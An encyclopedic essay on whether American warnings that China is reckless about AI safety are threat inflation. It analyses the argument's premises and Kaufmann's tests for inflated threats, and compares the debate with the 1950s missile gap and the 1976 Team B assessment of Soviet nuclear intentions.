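# Threat inflation about Chinese AI recklessness in US politics

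## The claim, and what threat inflation means

Since about 2018, American technology executives, investors, defence contractors and politicians have argued that the United States must not restrain its artificial intelligence (AI) industry, because China would not restrain its own. They have used this argument to oppose safety rules and to ask for public money. Critics answer that many of these warnings are threat inflation, a term foreign policy scholars use for presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. The two sides disagree about China and about how far to trust speakers who benefit from being believed.

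Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a brief version of the claim in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies had just called for a global slowdown in AI development. Pressed on this by the CNN presenter Jake Tapper, Johnson replied that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would take away America's edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In the same remarks, he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

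### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. China will not slow its AI development for the sake of safety, whatever the United States does.
2. If the United States holds back and China does not, China will take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than American restraint would prevent.

The usual conclusion is that the United States should not regulate AI, should spend more on it, or both. The case against regulation follows fairly directly, but the case for spending also requires showing, programme by programme, that the money would lengthen the American lead.

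Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its lead, but he only implied that China would carry on regardless. The executives wanted a global slowdown, whereas he answered about an American one. A government that would not stop alone might stop if its rival did, so evidence against unilateral restraint is not enough to reject mutual restraint. Johnson expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" on AI, though he rejected an international regulator.

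*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attacks the argument without disputing anything about China's intentions. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts the race for the sake of argument but rejects three assumptions behind the belief: that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This figure supports his case less than he supposes, because if a lead lasts only months, a delay of months is enough to lose it, as Johnson fears. Abiri's objection works better against the idea that winning the race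 would be decisive.

### Four claims that speakers run together

Speakers usually combine the premise that China will not slow down with other claims about China, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that China is ahead or catching up. This is a capability claim, meaning one about what a rival has or can do, and outsiders can check it against chips, models and test scores. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data firm Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War", and linked it to a letter about China's surging capabilities. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, opens *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* with the episode. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications and identifies a body of critics who think claims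 about China's AI capabilities are overstated. One of these critics counted 61 notable American machine-learning models against 15 Chinese ones. Such counts go out of date quickly, as the shrinking gap Abiri describes suggests.

A different claim is that China is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Transformer also notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI,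 but their budgets are far smaller than those of their American rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Another kind of claim concerns misuse. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, said in 2023 that Chinese leaders see the technology as "a way to achieve population control" and sell surveillance systems to other governments (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). Such claims are about what China does with AI that works as intended, and have no bearing on whether Chinese developers guard against malfunctions.

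The argument against regulation depends on the recklessness claim, which is that China ignores AI safety, or would not slow down even if the United States did. Few speakers state this outright. Most say that China is catching up or racing to AGI, and only imply that it ignores safety. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, came close to stating it in January 2025 when he complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had burdened American firms "without asking whether China would do the same", though he did not say whether it would.

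The stated claims give listeners no good reason to accept the implied one. How far behind a country is doesn't show whether it is reckless. A government that wants AI for social control has, if anything, more reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

Even the recklessness claim has two parts, that China will not slow AI development and that it ignores safety, and the first can be true without the second. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and rejected American calls to slow down. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relays the comments from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao also wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. So an influential Chinese adviser does oppose a slowdown, as some Americans predicted. But his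 comments are poor evidence that China ignores safety. Chinese rules and the conduct of Chinese firms are better evidence on that question than any one adviser's views.

### Defining and testing threat inflation

Definitions of threat inflation differ mainly over motive. Thrall and Cramer, the editors of *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), describe it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify", which makes purpose part of the definition. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the libertarian Cato Institute, defines it more broadly as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and notes that it "need not involve lying". For example, someone could warn beginners on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by telling them true stories from the Canadian Rockies. The warning would exaggerate the danger by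 leaving out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

The broader sense is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing what the speaker was thinking. It only requires comparing the claim with the evidence available when the speaker made it. A warning made without evidence is inflated even if it later comes true, and a warning that proves false may still have been reasonable if the evidence at the time supported it. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, did not exist, but that alone does not show that the people who warned of it inflated the threat.

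The evidence available differs between speakers, so a claim should be compared with what its speaker knew or could readily have found out. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) describes how the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons in October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, but withheld forty caveats and dissents. A columnist could have repeated the published part in good faith, but an official who had read the dissents could not have done so.

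Kaufmann also offers four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution, any one of which is enough:

- the claim goes beyond anything that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- the speaker asserts the worst case on a string of questions that have little to do with one another;
- the speaker holds alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence;
- the reasoning is circular.

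As an example of the last, he cites officials who treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions. The AI counterpart would be to infer from China's racing that it disregards safety, and from its supposed disregard for safety that it is racing. Another warning sign is a string of worst-case claims. Capability, ambition, misuse and carelessness are only loosely related, so an impartial analyst would be surprised to find the worst true of all of them at once.

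### What a speaker's interest proves

People who profit from a claim have a reason to make it whether or not it is true. That is a reason to check the claim, and it is no proof against it. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that China would or would not refuse to slow down, and then hears a lobbyist say that it would refuse. If the lobbyist would say so nine times in ten when it is true, and also nine times in ten when it is false, the odds stay even. The listener has learned nothing about China, and in particular has not learned that the claim is false. A more scrupulous speaker, who would say it nine times in ten if true but only three times in ten if false, should move the listener from 50 percent to 75. (Economists have formal models of interested speakers, which refine the point.)

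The incentive to mention China is strong. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Yet Transformer, which quotes her, acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, and He and Heeks found that some critics of the AI cold war story attribute it partly to genuine belief.

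The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and has close links with the AI company Anthropic. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites experts who see both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. That reading suits Beijing, but it deserves to be heard and checked as fully as Johnson's.

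### Why inflated threats succeed

Many theorists of democracy expect open debate to weed out bad arguments for war, because the voters who would bear the burden of a war have good reason to examine them. Kaufmann identified five reasons this "marketplace of ideas" failed over Iraq: the administration changed what the debate was about; it controlled intelligence; the presidency carries an authority on foreign policy that outside critics lack; the press, independent experts and the opposition party did not push back; and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis. Public support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003.

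The mechanism most relevant to AI is changing the subject, an idea Kaufmann takes from the theory of voting. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can raise a second issue that divides its opponents. If enough people come to think the new issue matters more, the faction becomes a majority without having changed anyone's mind about the old one. Before 2002, the question about Iraq was whether the United States could contain a regional aggressor, and most experts thought it could. The administration replaced that question with whether Hussein would attack Americans directly. Andreessen described something close to this from his own experience. He said that people in Washington start out hostile to technology companies when they discuss AI alone, but once someone mentions China, the "exact same person" wants those companies to succeed.

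People debated Hussein's attitude to risk less than any other part of the case. None of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended the 2002 hearings questioned what the administration said about his intentions. Kaufmann's explanation is that no politician can risk looking soft by suggesting that a foreign enemy may be less hostile than claimed.

The Iraq case is an imperfect guide to the debate over Chinese AI. Kaufmann studied a president who wanted a war and controlled most of the secret information. The argument about AI comes largely from private firms, and outsiders can test many Chinese models. Kaufmann warns against predicting from a single case, though he thinks every cause he identifies, except the shock of September 11, is a lasting feature of American politics.

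Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) tries to explain, through coalitions, why great powers such as imperial Germany, Japan and Victorian Britain harmed themselves by expanding too far. Groups with narrow interests in colonies, arms or protected markets backed one another's programmes, a practice known as logrolling, and defended the whole package as necessary for national survival. Often they came to believe it. One recurring myth is that gains and losses accumulate, so any small defeat may bring down everything. In 1898 British leaders reasoned that the presence of a handful of French explorers at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, could lead to the damming of the river, the loss of the Suez Canal and the collapse of the British economy, and they came to the brink of war over it. Snyder argues that no step in this reasoning stands up to scrutiny.

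Snyder wrote about territory, so his account fits AI policy only loosely. The idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains lasting dominance resembles his idea of cumulative gains. An alliance between firms that want fewer rules and contractors that want military budgets would be a familiar kind of logrolling.

The Cato chapter says rival interests sometimes expose each other's exaggerations, as when an air force corrects an army's alarming estimates for fear of losing its own budget, but only when somebody stands to lose a lot. When a policy brings large gains to a few people and small losses to everyone, the few gather the information and the rest reasonably stay uninformed. AI is a mixed case. Transformer describes a fight over export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips to China, in which Anthropic favours tighter limits and the chipmaker Nvidia opposes them. But both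 companies argue in terms of beating China. Their dispute puts the policy under scrutiny but does little to change the race narrative, the account of AI as a contest that one country wins and the other loses.

Thrall and Cramer's collection, which concentrates on Iraq and the war on terror, presents domestic political explanations like these alongside three others. Realists explain threat inflation by the distribution of power between states, psychologists by errors of judgement such as a bias towards hawkish choices, and constructivists by shared ideas about which countries are enemies. The contributors do not fully agree, even about Iraq. The choice of explanation matters in practice for AI, because more candid lobbyists would do little to correct a bias that the people they lobby already have.

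### Risk attitudes and signals

A risk attitude is how much a government or firm fears a catastrophe, and what it would give up to avoid one. Observers can't see it directly, so they have to infer it from conduct, which supports more than one reading. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst whose book won over many doubters before the Iraq war, called Saddam Hussein one of the most reckless leaders of modern history, based largely on seven decisions between 1974 and 1993. Pollack considered one of these, a 1976 confrontation with Syria, a blunder made without weighing the risks at all, while Kaufmann saw it as successful pressure on Syria to release river water. Kaufmann thought that none of the seven decisions strongly supported Pollack's claim.

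Statements of intent are of limited help because most of them are cheap talk, meaning that an insincere speaker could make them as easily as a sincere one. Gao's "Development is paramount" was cheap talk, and so would be a Chinese pledge to put safety first. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but rivals often do not.

A costly signal is an action that a sincere actor would take but an insincere one would not, because the sacrifice would be too great. If a Chinese company finished a powerful model and held it back for months of safety tests while its competitors sold theirs, it would give up money that a company indifferent to safety would keep.

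## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Although spy planes can photograph missile launchers, the United States took four years to establish that the supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) did not exist. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years.

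### How the belief arose

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. On 7 November a panel under H. Rowan Gaither presented a secret report to President Eisenhower's National Security Council. The panel's original subject was civil defence shelters, according to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, but its report went much further. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which America's bomber force, Strategic Air Command (SAC), would be "almost completely vulnerable". It recommended spending another $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defence over five years. Its main points soon reached the newspapers.

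Late in 1957 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collection by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier forecast of a "bomber gap" of about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, Air Force Intelligence kept the 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

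Phillips (1959), in *The Growing Missile Gap*, repeated the figures that the columnist Joseph Alsop had published the previous July: 100 Soviet ICBMs in 1959, 500 in 1960, 1,000 in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963, against 130 American ones. Alsop said he was drawing on US intelligence, but his figure for 1961 was double what the agencies had thought possible even with a crash programme. Phillips, a retired Army general, saw "every reason to believe" that the Russians would reach these totals.

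In August 1958 John F. Kennedy, then a senator, gave the fear a formula. In Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, the two sides are in stalemate only if:

Soviet striking power + Soviet defences + American vulnerability ≤ American retaliatory power + American defences + Soviet vulnerability

Kennedy called this "somewhat oversimplified". He judged all six terms unfavourable to the United States without putting a number on any of them. He said the balance would probably tip so far from 1960 to 1964 that the Soviet Union would have "a new shortcut to world domination". This comes close to the series of worst-case claims that Kaufmann treats as a sign of inflation. Kennedy conceded that the United States could still devastate the Soviet Union in reply, so his argument also depended on Soviet willingness to take that risk. He pointed to Hitler's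 "illogical decisions" and warned that a totalitarian government might attack anyway.

### What each party stood to gain

The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and its best argument for them was a large Soviet force. Its officers found an ally in Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to be president. Symington got some of his information from Thomas Lanphier, his former assistant, who by then worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM.

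In August 1958 Lanphier told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency's staff were undercounting Soviet missile tests. An Air Force colonel investigated and found no evidence of this. The Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. According to Kaplan, Lanphier doubted the count because, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had carried out only six could not soon deploy hundreds. Over the following months CIA analysts reasoned the same way, but began to doubt the forecast that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles.

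Kennedy used the gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and again when he ran for president, according to the host of the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Alsop supported him, according to the historian Christopher Preble. The Eisenhower administration had the opposite interest because it wanted to hold down military spending. Symington (1960), in *Let's Clear Up the Confusion About National Defense Now*, blamed the missile lag on "one cause and one cause only", the administration's refusal to pay for production.

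The Army and the Navy also had an interest, since they competed with the Air Force for the same budget, and their forecasts were the lowest. This is the kind of correction by rivals favored in the Cato chapter, but it failed. CIA and Air Force officials discounted the low figures partly because they so obviously suited the Army and the Navy. Yet these were the most accurate forecasts available, which shows the risk of judging a claim by its source.

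### The forecasts and the count

The table gives the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that American intelligence forecast for two dates. The forecasts from February 1960 and June 1961, and the actual numbers, come from an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The August 1960 forecasts come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 forecasts come from the declassified text of that month's estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

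| Date of forecast | Mid-1961, CIA or majority | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, CIA or majority | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

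Even the Army and Navy forecasts of August 1960, which put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 for mid-1961 and 200 for mid-1963, were too high. The September 1961 estimate still overstated the current number but was right about 1963.

The agencies disagreed much less about the present than about the future. In August 1960 most of them thought the Soviet Union had deployed about ten ICBMs. The gap was always a forecast, and for years politicians compared the number of missiles analysts estimated the Soviet Union *could* build with the number the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the new estimate was of what the Soviet Union probably would do. The projected gap shrank at once, and Symington complained that the public was being misled. Gates's approach was better, but it required judging Soviet intentions, so his critics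 could suspect that he had shaped the estimate to suit the budget.

### How photographs settled the question

The first good evidence against a crash programme was the slow pace of testing, which American radar and other sensors could track from outside the Soviet Union. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the total number of Soviet ICBM tests to reach 30 to 40 by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959 the total was 25, and it concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate".

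A slow programme might still have produced many missiles, so the CIA had to look for launchers. It had been flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union since 1956, and in August 1957 one photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. But the planes never covered most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have put missiles, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months in the middle of the controversy because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that as long as some territory remained unseen, Air Force analysts could insist that the missiles were there. SAC's intelligence officers went further and gave briefings claiming that ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

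In early 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, reasoned that the lack of other confirmed sites mattered because a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. An effort of that size should have left traces even where no plane had flown. On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia, among other targets. Soviet forces shot it down, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended.

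Satellites took over that August, when the CIA's Corona programme succeeded at the fourteenth attempt. The satellite dropped its film back to earth. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but this one mission brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961 analysts had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. This helped them identify several sites under construction and rule out many suspected ones.

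Two other discoveries helped to explain the small numbers. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, and analysts gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a second generation of ICBMs. The forecasts had assumed a large deployment of the first generation, the SS-6, but Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile, because the SS-6 was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing.

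According to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, on 6 September 1961 the agencies' estimates of Soviet missile strength for the middle of that year still ranged from "a few" to 125. A new estimate on 21 September put the number at 10 to 25, though the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. Four days later, Alsop himself reported the drop in his column. Analysts still claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and Day writes that definitive proof came from a satellite mission later that year.

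### Why American missile programmes grew anyway

The government was already spending money on new weapons by the time the photographs came in. After Sputnik it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. President Kennedy's officials began to play down the gap in February 1961, but in March he asked Congress for more submarine-launched Polaris missiles and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force kept in underground silos.

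These programmes also had a justification that did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research organisation that the Air Force funded, argued in 1959 that what mattered was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack. On this view, bombers parked in the open were a weakness even if the Soviet arsenal was fairly small, and submarines and silos were the remedy. But his argument depended on the Soviet force being large enough to hit the bases. Kaplan points out that after 1958 RAND received its intelligence estimates only from the Air Force. Its analysts checked their conclusions against a figure of 150 Soviet missiles, which they thought was cautious, and did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

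The September estimate still said that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and this was correct. A later US estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the number in mid-1964 at 205 to 235, so the build-up that believers in the missile gap had predicted came about three years late.

### The case for the believers

Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Americans who took him at his word made the same mistake as CIA analysts, who accepted in June 1959 that mass production had begun.

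Kennedy's defenders can also cite the official figures. Day shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy in July 1960, contrary to the story that Kennedy knew nothing of the intelligence until he took office. But the official forecast at the time was 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the plans Symington had cited two years earlier called for 65 American Atlas missiles in 1961. Kennedy's claim that October that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s was wrong, but it went no further than the CIA's own numbers implied, so he did not inflate the threat, at least on the number of missiles.

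Advocates of caution argued that underestimating Soviet missile strength could lead to the country's destruction, whereas overestimating it would cost only money. Kennedy said that saving on defence risked a disaster that "would destroy all budgets". General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, calculated in January 1960 that 150 ICBMs and 150 shorter-range missiles could destroy 95 percent of America's retaliatory forces if no bombers were on alert in the air. The official forecast for mid-1961 was close to 150 Soviet ICBMs.

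Fear of a surprise attack can explain why the Air Force dispersed its bombers and pressed to keep some of them airborne, but not why it successfully resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters. Officers said that shelters would cost too much, perhaps $10 billion, and might not keep out radiation. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne alert, which brought the Air Force larger budgets. If he is right, the Air Force's warnings were motivated by its budget as well as by fear of attack.

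Overestimating Soviet missile numbers did harm beyond the money spent. Belfield and Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the American rush brought sooner the weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

### The comparison with AI

Belfield and Ruhl compare the missile gap with what they call the "frothier warnings about an 'AI gap' with China". They point out that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of semiconductors, influential AI research and AI talent. They also cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who thinks advances in AI are easy to fake, so a country could frighten its rivals into chasing abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles worked in a similar way. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of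 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also made the comparison with the missile gap.

The declassified 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBMs. Belfield and Ruhl, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, write that it gave exactly four, against about forty American ones, but the figure of four comes from later analysis. Ellsberg's ratio of ten to one in America's favour holds for the actual numbers, though nobody could have been sure of it in September 1961.

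The comparison fits claims that China is ahead in AI better than it fits the argument against regulation. Those who warned of the missile gap said that the United States was behind or soon would be, so evidence of an American lead refuted them. Johnson and others who oppose a slowdown usually say that the United States leads and must not lose its lead. Evidence like Belfield and Ruhl's, that America was ahead in chips, research and talent, supports the first of these claims and does not refute the second.

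Part of the difference is timing, since Kennedy was also warning in 1958 of a lead about to disappear. But he said when it would disappear, and by then satellites could count the launchers. Johnson's warning has no date, and it depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. The satellite photographs of 1961 did not settle that kind of question even about the Soviet Union. They showed how many missiles Khrushchev had, but not whether he would have risked war with more.

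## Team B and the claim that Soviet leaders did not fear nuclear war

In December 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B told the American government that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. This is a closer precedent than the missile gap for the claim that China ignores AI safety, because it concerned a rival's attitude to catastrophe, which satellites could not observe. It also had a similar implication for policy, that Americans would be alone in holding back to avoid a disaster only they feared.

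### The 1976 exercise

American intelligence agencies regularly issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, which some outside critics thought too mild. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House, wanted outsiders to review the same secret data, and George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* describes the purpose as testing whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet aims. Team B's members came "by design from the group of critics" who already held that view.

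The outside group on Soviet objectives, one of three, became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Those who worked with him included retired generals, former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They had at most twelve weeks to write their report, which they admitted was hasty and flawed.

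The Team B exercise could show that someone could make an alarming case from the data, but not that this case was better than a reassuring one, because nobody asked another team to make the most reassuring case the data would bear. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee later called outside review legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, but complained that the team represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion".

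### The argument that Soviet leaders expected to win

In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B mainly accused US intelligence analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. The intelligence agencies had plenty of photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not why it wanted them. According to Team B, the analysts filled this gap by assuming that Soviet leaders, like Americans, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide.

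Team B thought Soviet leaders had concluded that a nuclear war "could be fought and won". It wrote that they would avoid a general nuclear war if they could, and hoped to defeat capitalism by other means. But it believed they sought a large enough nuclear advantage to be "less deterred than we" from using the weapons as a last resort, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Pipes made the argument publicly in July 1977, in an essay for the magazine *Commentary*, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". In a talk that October, he predicted that the Soviet Union would surpass the United States in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977). The case was based on evidence about Soviet doctrine, civil defence and the size of the Soviet forces.

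Soviet military writers followed Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as an extension of politics, and made no exception for nuclear war. The Harvard Crimson's *An Impossible Dream* traces this view to committees of politicians, officers and scientists who supposedly decided by 1959 that nuclear weapons were the decisive instruments of modern war, though it concedes that "we know little" about their discussions. Team B instead dated the decision to "sometime in the 1960's", after a debate under Khrushchev. Neither account cites a record of the decision.

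The evidence on civil defence was more concrete. It came from satellite photographs and recent emigrants, and included shelters in built-up areas, factories reinforced against blast, and evacuation drills. The programme employed about 50,000 people and cost the equivalent of about $1 billion a year. According to a 1969 Soviet manual, such measures could limit losses to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population. Team B reasoned that a government resigned to mutual destruction would not spend so much on surviving it. However, a government that feared an American attack and could not be sure of preventing one would also have reason to build shelters.

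Team B's case was strongest on the size of Soviet forces. US intelligence agencies had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the missile gap and then underestimated it. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of ICBMs, but four years later they predicted that it would soon have more than the United States. They had also just doubled their estimate of Soviet military spending, partly because of a source who had seen the Soviet budget. Team B argued that the build-up exceeded what deterrence required and compared it to Nazi rearmament in the 1930s.

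### How missing evidence became evidence

American submarines carrying nuclear missiles were a serious obstacle to any Soviet plan to win a nuclear war, because they could hide in the ocean and retaliate. Navies usually hunted submarines by sound, and the Soviet Union lagged at this. Since the mid-1960s it had also spent heavily on other methods, such as detecting magnetic disturbances or the traces a submarine leaves in the water. American intelligence agencies had seen the research but no working system, and they thought Soviet success unlikely within ten years.

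Team B's report called the absence of a system "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some detectors in secret. The obvious alternative was that the research had failed. American intelligence would have seen nothing in either case, so the lack of evidence was no reason to prefer concealment. In 1960, the CIA analyst Roland Inlow could draw a conclusion from the absence of missile sites only because hundreds of missiles should have left traces. Still, Team B did not assert that the hidden detectors existed. It asked for a review by neutral scientists and firmly concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

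Team B acknowledged that Soviet leaders had been cautious and had backed down from confrontations with the United States, even when doing so was humiliating. It attributed both this caution and Khrushchev's apparent acceptance of mutual deterrence to military weakness, and expected the caution to fade as Soviet strength grew. When Soviet officials told foreigners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, Team B assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. It took belligerent statements to Soviet audiences as sincere because it believed Communist rulers could not mislead their own officials without disorganising the state.

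Each of these judgements is defensible. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", but he could have said so whether or not he believed it. Together, though, the judgements meant that Team B would have counted almost nothing Soviet leaders said or did as evidence that they feared nuclear war. This is the double standard for alarming and reassuring evidence that Kaufmann lists among the signs of threat inflation.

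### The Committee on the Present Danger

Team B's conclusions soon became part of a political campaign. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that Nitze founded with former Under Secretary of State Eugene Rostow and others, held its official founding meeting on 19 October 1976, according to the Online Archive of California. Powerbase's wiki article *Committee on the Present Danger* reports that details of Team B's work reached the *Boston Globe* the next day, and names Pipes, Nitze, Foy Kohler and William Van Cleave as Committee members who had worked on Team B. The Senate Intelligence Committee never established who was behind the leaks, but found the press accounts garbled and one-sided. Readers could not check those accounts against Team B's report because it stayed secret.

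In 1977 Pipes wrote the Committee's paper "What Is the Soviet Union Up To?". In a 1986 interview, he summarised his answer as being that the Soviet Union sought "global hegemony" by military, political and economic means (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes*).

The Committee's main target was SALT II, a treaty President Carter negotiated with Brezhnev to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Nitze warned of a Soviet first strike aimed at American weapons rather than cities. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he and Carter both wanted to modernise American forces, but Carter's team expected the treaty to help win votes in Congress for new weapons, whereas Nitze expected it to weaken support for them. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

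The campaigners' interests varied. Pipes, a professor, had no weapons to sell but stood to gain influence. Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger*, a hostile account, describes the group as a link between anticommunist intellectuals and the arms industry. It adds that three conservative organisations to which Committee members belonged spent almost $4 million opposing SALT II. Team B itself suspected CIA analysts of playing down the Soviet build-up to protect arms control talks.

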